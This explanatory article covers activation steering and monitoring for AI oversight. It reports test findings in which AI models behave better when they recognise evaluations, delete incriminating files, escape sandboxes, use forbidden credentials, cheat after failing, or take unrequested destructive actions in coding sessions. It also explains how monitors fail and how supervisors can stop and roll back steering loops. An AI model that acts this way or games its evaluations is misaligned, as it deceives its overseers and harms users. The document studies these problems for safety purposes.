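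Retraining the probe recovered the concept in most of Goodfire's tests. In the number game tests, the trained models processed games that the original model had played, and in the harmfulness tests they processed answers from an existing collection. A new probe that sorts these examples correctly shows that the network still distinguishes familiar kinds of misbehaviour. It can't show whether the network also distinguishes an unfamiliar kind that training might have produced, because nobody would have had labelled examples of it.

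Retraining too often can also cause problems. In a toy network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly located the direction of an unwanted concept and removed it. When they did this at intervals of 20 steps or more, linear probes could still read the concept well between removals. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network kept using the concept, and a nonlinear probe recovered it almost completely. A developer relying on the frequently updated linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the concept was gone.

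## Steering in safety tests before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it in invented situations where it could do harm, such as a company inbox with incriminating files that the model could delete. If the model recognises the test, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make the results misleading.

Suppose a model would act harmfully in 5% of such situations in real use, but recognises 80% of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those. It would then act harmfully in only 0.2 × 5% = 1% of all tests. In a set of 100 tests, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harmful action.

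Anthropic withheld the full results of testing Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this explanation from the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks.

Researchers can use steering to investigate whether a model avoids harmful actions because it recognises that it is being tested. They look for directions in the activations that are linked to recognising a test, weaken them while the model runs, and repeat the test scenarios. If harmful actions become more common, recognition may have been preventing them. As a control, researchers also steer in random or unrelated directions.

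### The tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes this procedure. The researchers chose 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active on tests of misconduct as training went on. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of prompts, such as one prompt about an AI being tested in a simulated conversation and another about an AI talking to a user.

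They steered at every token and tuned the strengths by trial and error, aiming for the largest effect that left the text coherent. A classifier removed garbled answers from the results. The table shows what happened in three sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Answers that mention a test, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, recognition weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 "honeypots" that tempt the model to do wrong | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
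| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, weakening any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Ten random features of the same size as the chosen ones reduced these mentions by less, and none led to a harmful action.

The older Claude Sonnet 4 acted harmfully in about 11% of the honeypots without steering. Anthropic notes that the steered Sonnet 4.5 never exceeded this rate, but with only 100 prompts, 9% and 11% are too close to tell apart. The difference is clearer for research sabotage, where Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. The financial crime scenarios are also reassuring, since the model rarely mentioned a test in them and steering still produced no harmful actions.

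In one honeypot, the model plays a company assistant that has been sharing confidential techniques with students. An upcoming scan may expose this, and a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files, without mentioning a test. When the researchers weakened the vector that represents testing as opposed to conversation, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

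The original refusal may therefore have depended on the model recognizing the test without saying so. But the steered model did not reason about the deletion at all. Anthropic says this is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves in these scenarios. The steering may have led the model to take every available action, or impaired its reasoning.

The researchers repeated the procedure in 50 longer audits, in which another AI model invents a scenario and plays it out with the model under test. They had to steer less strongly to keep the text coherent. Weakening the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour much more than steering random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. In one audit, it trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the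 policy.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and its rate of harmful actions in the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for some of the improvement during training, but not all of it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also argues that it doesn't account for everything, because the model improved even in tests that it could not tell apart from situations in ordinary use.

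Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering. The researchers took 1,000 honeypot answers from the earlier version and kept those that didn't mention a test. Among these, the four features that had grown during training predicted which answers were harmful only slightly better than chance. Strongly weakening a feature can change behaviour even if its natural variation explains little of the difference between answers.

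### Later Claude models

Anthropic again found modest increases in some kinds of misconduct when it steered Claude Opus 4.6, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi adds that steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on unspoken recognition, which would make a small increase in misconduct less reassuring. In the earlier numerical example, if steering lowered recognition only from 80% to 60%, the harmful rate would rise from 1% to 2%, well below the 5% in real use.

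Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a more standardised version of the procedure. An automated pipeline wrote the prompts for three vectors, which represented an agent recognising a test, an agent whose outputs are monitored, and an agent that behaves differently when observed. The researchers scaled each vector to about a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, roughly the strongest setting that left the text intact, and subtracted it at every layer. For controls, they built vectors in the same way from neutral pairs, such as a sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving.

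Weakening the vectors reduced mentions of tests and moderately increased misconduct in the audits. Cooperation with human misuse rose most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without steering. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of the model, so the figures may not apply to the version it gave to its partners.

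Anthropic also estimated how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. It trained a version of the model to describe individual activations in words, then checked whether the descriptions referred to testing. In one audit, the model refused to help a user buy enriched uranium and discussed the risks of nuclear proliferation. The descriptions of its activations referred to a safety evaluation, though such descriptions can include invented details.

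The model showed recognition in 7.6% of audit turns, usually without saying so, judging by this measure and what it wrote. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed any sign of it. Anthropic cautions that the rate might be higher in real situations with more at stake.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three vectors, deception and important omissions rose slightly more than in previous models, but the effect was still modest. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic described the effects on behaviour as modest so far. For Mythos 5, released the same month, Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of test recognition. The model again often recognised tests, sometimes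 without saying so.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

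The same article reports that Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall could reflect better conduct, more suspicion of being tested, or both. Repeating the scenarios while weakening the models' recognition of tests would help to distinguish these explanations.

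Outside readers have asked for this kind of evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour when a model recognises a test. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for test recognition, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns rather than whole transcripts. A score of 6 means that an investigator using interpretability tools linked the recognition to a specific choice the model made, but a link found by reading activations doesn't show what the model would have chosen without the recognition.

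### Hidden tendency or side effect

An increase in misconduct under steering has at least two explanations. The model may have a harmful tendency that it shows only when it does not recognise a test, in which case the steered behaviour shows how the model would behave in real use. Or the steering may have caused the misconduct by removing something the model needs in order to behave well.

Random directions only partly address the second explanation. In the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, a push of a given size in a random direction didn't usually produce harmful actions, but ten directions are a small sample. If one random feature in ten could cause harmful actions, a sample of ten would still have a 35% chance of including none. The researchers also matched the random features in size only to the other autoencoder features. The vectors built from prompt pairs, including the one in the file-deletion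 example, varied in length and had no size-matched control. The neutral sentence pairs used for Mythos Preview more closely match how the chosen vectors were built.

Neither kind of control can show that a vector represents *only* test recognition. The vector might also represent caution, as the apology vector in the earlier example also represented anger. Weakening it would then make the model less cautious, while a random direction would have no such effect. Anthropic raises this possibility for Sonnet 4.5 but considers it less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Mythos Preview vector for agents that behave differently when observed, because its prompts describe how an agent behaves.

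Even a vector that represented only suspicion could give misleading test results. A model that detects something false about a request may classify it as a test, a fraud or an attempt at misuse. Anthropic raises this possibility in its card for Opus 4.6, in the passage thezvi quotes. Checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also check in real use. The Mythos Preview results are compatible with this. Cooperation with misuse rose most, while power-seeking and self-preservation, where a hidden aim might show, hardly changed. But a model that is more willing to help with misuse when unobserved would produce the same pattern.

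thezvi suggests that it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. One possible experiment would use real attempts at misuse from ordinary conversations in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If weakening the vector makes the model cooperate there too, the vector is affecting more than test recognition. Researchers could also weaken vectors for caution or for suspicion of fraud, which would be harder controls to beat than random ones.

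Steering could also damage the model's reasoning because, as Astral Codex Ten explains, a network may use a concept in unexpected places. Removing garbled answers would miss a model that writes fluently but fails to consider the consequences of an action, as may have happened when Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files.

The effect of steering also depends on its strength. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Researchers steered it with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". The model searched less when they weakened the feature, because it did the task by ordinary means, and also when they strengthened it, because it refused to continue. In other scenarios, a moderate increase in such a feature made misconduct more common, and a larger increase led to refusals.

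Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness, so weak steering makes the action more likely and strong steering triggers a refusal. As with the Qwen disclaimer feature, testing at only one strength could therefore give a misleading result.

The rate of harmful behaviour under steering is not an estimate of the rate in real use. It may be too low because the model still partly recognises that it is being tested, or too high because steering also weakens its good judgement. The rate is more useful as a warning, since a large increase gives the developer a reason to build more realistic tests, which Anthropic also recommends. A small increase is encouraging only if a separate measurement shows that the model recognises tests less often, not just that it mentions them less often.

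### Emotions and destructive actions

Anthropic has also used steering to investigate misconduct it had already seen. In internal use, early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions during coding sessions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked them to delete or changing a live database in response to a question. The researchers cut the transcripts off just before such an action and had the model continue from there, with and without steering. Because the situations came from real work, there is less concern that the model recognized them as tests.

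Many of the vectors represented emotions. The researchers built these with the story-based method from Anthropic's April 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues. UK AISI later adapted the method for its steering tools. Anthropic reports that steering with emotion vectors can shift a model's preferences and behaviour in ways that fit the emotion. It also warns that readings from the vectors can reflect the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and it draws no firm conclusion about whether the model feels anything.

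The effects on destructive actions were less intuitive:

| Vectors strengthened | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful and relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful characters, such as cautious and perfectionist | More | Fewer |

Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to deliberate (write out its reasoning before acting), which usually makes it consider the risks. An operator who steers a coding agent toward calm to make it steadier might therefore make it less steady.

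This evidence is stronger in some respects than the evidence on test recognition. General damage from steering is unlikely to explain the results, because it should affect destructive actions in the same way whichever emotion the researchers strengthened. The researchers also measured the same directions in ordinary transcripts without steering. Readings for positive emotions were higher just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar sessions, and readings for negative emotions and careful characters were lower.

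The results don't identify a mood that is safe in general. Elsewhere in its tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that readings for desperation rose as the model repeatedly failed a task and fell once it cheated. This finding comes from readings alone, so it doesn't show that desperation causes cheating. If desperation does contribute, a negative emotion could make one kind of misconduct more likely and another less likely. Anthropic ran the destructive-action experiments on a version of the model that was more prone to such actions, and it believes they are much rarer in the final version.

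### Who runs and checks the tests

Anthropic controlled nearly every step of the tests in its system cards. Its researchers chose the vectors for Sonnet 4.5 and set the steering strengths, and its pipeline generated the prompts behind the Mythos Preview vectors. AI models carried out and scored the audits. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 to grade its main audit results.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises this arrangement in a later model's card. Most of the evaluators come from the same family of models as the one under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimates test recognition. It concludes that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

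The Sonnet 4.5 card gives the full wording of its four prompt pairs, so outsiders could build similar vectors for an open model and test them in their own scenarios. They couldn't check the results for Claude, because steering it requires access to its activations, which Anthropic does not offer to the public. The autoencoder features are specific to Anthropic's model.

Outsiders can examine the reporting. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula says its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* was meant to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not to evaluate the models.

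Help Net Security reports that UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. An outside tester can study a model's behaviour without seeing its activations, but would need to read and change them to repeat a steering test. With that access, the tester could choose the vectors, controls and strengths before seeing any results, which would make it harder for anyone to pick the settings that gave the most convenient answer.

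## How people can supervise and stop these loops

When developers test steering before release, they can choose each intervention and study its results. A steering loop in daily use makes far more changes than anyone could approve one at a time. People can still choose its setpoint, approve its steering directions, and limit how strongly and how long it steers. They can also watch a reading that the controller doesn't use, stop the loop, and restore the earlier state. How many of these things they can do while the loop runs depends on its speed.

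### Decisions for each loop speed

| Where the loop runs | What people fix beforehand | What people can do while it runs | How they restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between layers | Setpoint, directions, limits on strength | Nothing | Recompute the token without steering |
| Between tokens | The same, plus a time limit and a stopping rule | Stop a long answer at most | Discard the steered text and recompute the cache |
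| Between conversation turns | When a person must approve a change | Read the answer, adjust the strength, stop | Return to the last unsteered turn |
| Between training stages | The reward, the tests and the probes kept for checking | Review the results and decide whether to continue | Reload saved weights |

A controller can measure how far a politeness reading is from a target of 4, but it can't determine whether 4 is the right level for a company's customers. A person has to choose the target and record why, so that others can question the choice later.

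A person approving a direction needs to see descriptions of both what activates it and what it does to the model's output, because a single label may not describe both. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an AI agent that interprets sparse autoencoder features by finding the texts that activate them and testing their effects on the output. For most features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two descriptions did not match.

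Limits on steering strength have to cover the total as well as each step. Suppose a controller may add up to 2 units at each of 16 layers. Because layers add to the residual stream, the additions could total 32 units without breaking the limit at any layer. A time limit helps control the total across tokens, since steered entries build up in the cache.

The steering strength is often more informative than the controller's own reading, which can look normal when something has gone wrong elsewhere. If it takes twice as much steering as last week to hold the same reading, the users, the model or the measurement has changed. People also need a reading that the controller neither uses nor aims at, such as a check of the finished text or, in training, a held-out probe.

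### Activation monitoring with readable rules

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) expresses activation monitoring as rules that people can read. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations use tools such as Snort and YARA to share rules for recognising attacks. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* reports that the method was on the programme of the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference and is still a research project.

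The rules combine 23 "cognitive elements". Each is an instruction to the user (such as to click a link), a task (such as creating content), a behaviour (such as making threats) or a topic (such as taxation). To build a detector, the team collected about 300 short texts for each element and asked the model to revise each text while thinking about the element. They recorded the model's attention outputs in the middle and later layers, then trained a small network on them to estimate, for every five tokens, the probability that each element was present.

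The rule for phishing, in which a message tricks people into giving away information, is:

create content AND (tell the user to click OR tell the user to provide something OR personal information)

A rule takes effect once all its required elements have appeared within a chosen stretch of text, usually the whole conversation in the experiments. The system can then stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one or steer its activations. Steering would turn the monitor into a closed loop, but the team tested only detection.

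An operator who wants a graded score instead of a yes or no can use the geometric mean of the detector's probabilities, which stays low when one required element is missing. For example, the rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. If the detector gives taxation a probability of 0.9 and a threat 0.1, the score is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

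Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine rules, each with 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. On Mistral 7B, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations correctly passed was 96%. They also compared GAVEL with a classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse:

| Harmless conversations | False alarms, GAVEL | False alarms, classifier |
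|---|---|---|
| On subjects related to the misuse | Under 1% | 7% |
| UltraChat, a general collection | 8.8% | 3% |
| DialogueSum, everyday dialogues | 0.8% | 0% |

The rules were much better at separating misuse from similar harmless requests, but worse on general conversations, which make up most of the traffic in an ordinary product. The rates also depend on the set-up, with false-alarm rates for e-commerce scams of 0%, 4% and 14% in different parts of the paper. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the main test conversations, which may have made the task easier. On outside datasets, with rules generated automatically, GAVEL detected 76% to 98% of harmful examples.

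GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL on the plain conversations. But when the team diluted the harmful content with harmless chat, GPT-4 caught only 12% of conversations that reinforced delusions and 15% of those with election propaganda, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. GPT-4 is an old model, so a current one might do better. The team has not yet tested GAVEL against attackers who try to cause harm without activating the elements.

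### What a reviewer can check in a rule

Someone with no training in machine learning can find certain mistakes by reading the rules. The rule for election propaganda requires only content creation and electoral politics, so it also covers a neutral article on how to register to vote. The phishing rule has a smaller flaw. Its plain-language version includes telling the user to "grant" something, but its formula uses the element for "provide or give" instead of the separate element for "grant or approve". The definition for telling the user to go somewhere repeats the one for downloading software.

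How much of the conversation a rule covers is easier to miss. A reviewer who reads "threat AND taxation" may picture one threatening sentence about taxes. If the rule covers the whole conversation, a threat in a short story followed ten turns later by an unrelated tax question would also meet it.

Reviewers can't tell from reading the rule whether the detector for "threaten" responds to threats. They need to test it on threats and on similar messages that aren't threats, such as a polite reminder about a deadline. GAVEL also marks the words that triggered each element, so reviewers can check individual alerts, but it can't mark anything in the harmful conversations it misses.

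A rule that steers the model's activations would need further review. For example, the rule "Steer toward honesty if the model makes a threat" is easy to read, but its effect depends on the steering vector, strength and layer, which it doesn't specify.

### The cost of reviewing alerts

Even an accurate monitor can produce more alerts than people can review. Suppose a service gives one million answers a day, of which 10 are truly harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful answers and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones:

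- Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total: about 1,009 alerts
- Review time at five minutes each: about 84 hours a day

The service would need about eleven people working eight-hour shifts without breaks, and each would see fewer than one real case per shift on average. A million harmless conversations would produce 88,000 alerts at GAVEL's false-alarm rate on UltraChat, and reviewing them would take more than 7,300 hours.

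An automatic second check could reduce the reviewers' load. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alerts but only 5% of the false ones. About 8 real alerts and 50 false ones would remain, which take less than five hours to review. However, the two checks together would miss nearly two harmful answers a day instead of one. The reduction in work also assumes that the checks make different mistakes. Two probes trained on the same examples may raise the same false alarms, so the second would filter out almost none of them.

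Reviewing alerts doesn't reveal how many harmful answers the monitor has missed. In this example, there is one harmful answer among about 999,000 unflagged ones. Someone who read a random 1,000 of those would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Operators can estimate the detection rate with less effort by sending known harmful examples through the system, though the result applies only to the kinds of harm they included.

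### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*). The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people in charge should be able to understand what the system can and can't do. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that they should be able to interpret its output correctly and to override it, reverse it or decide not to use it. They also need a way to interrupt the system, such as a stop button, and should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

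Whether Article 14 covers a system depends mainly on its use. One group of high-risk systems is stand-alone AI used in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The other is AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A steered language model could therefore fall under Article 14 when it ranks job applicants but not when it writes poems.

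None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and set these dates:

| System | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Before the amendment, the date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. Other high-risk systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether a new steering vector would count as one of these changes. The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the Act's product list, so separate machinery rules may govern a steered robot arm.

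Article 14 concerns the system's operation and output, so an operator might comply without reading any activations. But for a steered model, a working stop button also has to deal with the steered entries left in the cache.

### Whether a supervisor can intervene well

The central difficulty is that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her point that losing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

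The operator's remaining job is often to watch the system and take over when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that an unskilled person can't do this because they wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take control.

A steering loop can leave its supervisor out of practice, because on most days the controller handles every ordinary disturbance. When it reaches its limit, the supervisor has to take over a conversation that the controller couldn't manage, perhaps without ever having set a steering strength by hand. Supervisors need practice with the controller switched off and with deliberately planted failures, since normal operation provides neither.

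When most alerts are false, reviewers can also learn to dismiss them. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right in about 1,000 of 1,009 cases but would miss all nine harmful answers that the monitor had caught. A manager who judged reviewers by accuracy or speed would rate this reviewer highly. Planting known harmful answers among the alerts would expose the problem, provided reviewers couldn't recognise them as planted.

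The Act's approach to automation bias may not be enough to prevent such failures. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on having providers make people aware of the bias and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. The paper also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty of awareness. A reviewer who must clear 96 alerts in a shift may understand automation bias and still have no time to question the system.

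Those arguments are legal and theoretical. The GAVEL tests involved no human reviewers, so they don't show how well people would judge alerts based on activations. Researchers could show reviewers the same conversations with and without the monitor's markings, include some wrong markings, and measure how often the reviewers correct those errors.

### How much interpretation AI agents can do

AI agents could take over part of the expert work of finding and checking directions. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAEScientist-Bench* with ten agents and 20 concepts, such as Portuguese, cats and clinical symptoms. For each concept, an agent had to choose one of 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. It could write test texts and see which features they activated, but it had no tool for steering with a feature before submitting its choice.

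The benchmark compared each choice with a reference feature that experts had selected. The rank score measures how active the feature is on the concept relative to all other features. Selectivity measures how well it separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The steering score is

100 × (concept score with steering − best control score) / 4

where an AI judge scores the concept's presence from 0 to 4, and the controls are the unsteered model and a random direction of the same size.

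| Measure | Best agent | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.4 | 100 |
| Selectivity | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

A different agent led on each of the three measures. The agents came close to the experts at finding features that recognise a concept but were far behind at finding ones that produce it. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, since the agents couldn't test steering and some of the expert features came from public collections already used for steering. Rank also makes up a third of the overall score, but a feature may not need a high rank score to steer well. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose a Portuguese feature that had a rank score of only 4 but steered slightly better than the expert's.

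The agents made mistakes that people still need to check for. Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible tests for Portuguese, then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English control (4.50) than to the Portuguese text (3.81). Steering with it had no effect. Software could catch this error by rejecting any feature that responds more strongly to a control than to its target.

Another error could be caught only by reading the text. The agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature that detects clinical symptoms, and the one it chose responded at 70.25 to a patient history that contained no symptoms. The agent dismissed this as negligible in its report. A person who read the history could see that the feature was probably detecting the format of medical records.

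When looking for a cat feature, Opus 5 tested a promising candidate on "Copycat killer" and rejected it because it responded to the letters "cat". An agent that is this careful on one task can be careless on another, so a reviewer can't assume it will always reason well.

Agents can still save people much of the search. Opus 5 compared an average of about 80 features per task, while a reviewer can focus on the one it submitted. The reviewer should see the original measurements as well as the agent's summary, and someone should run the steering test at several strengths. People also need to decide which side effects are acceptable. In the real estate task, Kimi K3 chose a broader feature than two other agents did. The broader feature steered more strongly, but the share of broken answers rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

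### Automatic fallback and false stops

A person who takes five minutes to review an alert is too slow to protect an answer in progress. In the GAVEL tests, Mistral 7B took 31.8 milliseconds per token, so it could write more than 9,000 tokens in those five minutes. The monitor added only 0.21 milliseconds per token. Software therefore has to stop the loop, and a person can investigate afterwards.

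The stopping mechanism should run outside the steered model, because after a large dose of steering, UK AISI's models often couldn't call their own tool for clearing it. The mechanism should also use a different measurement from the one the controller uses. If both rely on the same faulty probe, the controller may push the model in the wrong direction without triggering a stop.

The right fallback depends on what the steering is for:

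| Purpose of the loop | Possible fallback | Cost of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting tone | Switch off steering and rebuild the answer | A short delay |
| Preventing harmful answers | Hold the answer and keep the protection on | A missing or late answer |
| Moving a robot arm | Bring the arm to a safe position | An interrupted task |
| Training a model | Pause and save the weights | Idle computers |

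Switching off the vector is a poor default if the vector is a safety measure. Switching off activation capping, for example, would remove the limit just when the model had moved furthest from its usual character. Similarly, cutting power to a robot arm could make it drop what it was holding. Operators therefore have to decide what counts as a safe state before anything goes wrong.

False stops become common in long tasks. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a false stop, and the steps are independent, a task of 500 steps has a 39% chance of at least one:

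1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Lowering the chance per step to 0.01% reduces this to about 5%. Frequent interruptions give operators a reason to raise the threshold or turn the mechanism off, which would leave them without protection in a real emergency. An attacker who learns what triggers a stop could also cause one.

Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false stops, but consecutive readings often share the same error, and the extra wait lets a harmful change continue. A graded response may work better. A mild alarm could freeze the steering strength and trigger another check, while a severe one could stop the answer immediately. The controller should not be able to restart itself after a severe alarm. A person should find the cause before approving a restart.

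### Restoring the earlier state

To restore a conversation, the operator needs a saved copy from before steering began. They switch off the steering vector, remove any text written under steering and recompute the cache from the remaining text. Any steered text they keep, perhaps because the user has already seen it, will still influence the model.

The operator can test whether steering has fully stopped by giving the same text to the model and to a fresh copy that nobody has steered. With the same software and settings, both should assign nearly the same probabilities to the next token. A large difference means some part of the intervention is still active.

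To restore an earlier version of a trained model, the developer needs the weights saved before each training stage and the probes and tests used with them. A probe refitted to the later model may be inaccurate on the earlier one. The developer should also rerun the original tests after reloading, since an untested copy may be incomplete.

For either kind of loop, the record should include the setpoint, the exact vector with its layer and length, every change in strength, and the readings before and after each correction. Without this record, people may know that the model misbehaved but not which intervention to reverse.

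Restoring a model to an earlier state does not undo its actions elsewhere. If a steered agent has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file, restoring the model won't unsend the email or recover the file. People have to limit such actions in advance, either by restricting the agent's permissions or by requiring a person to approve each action.
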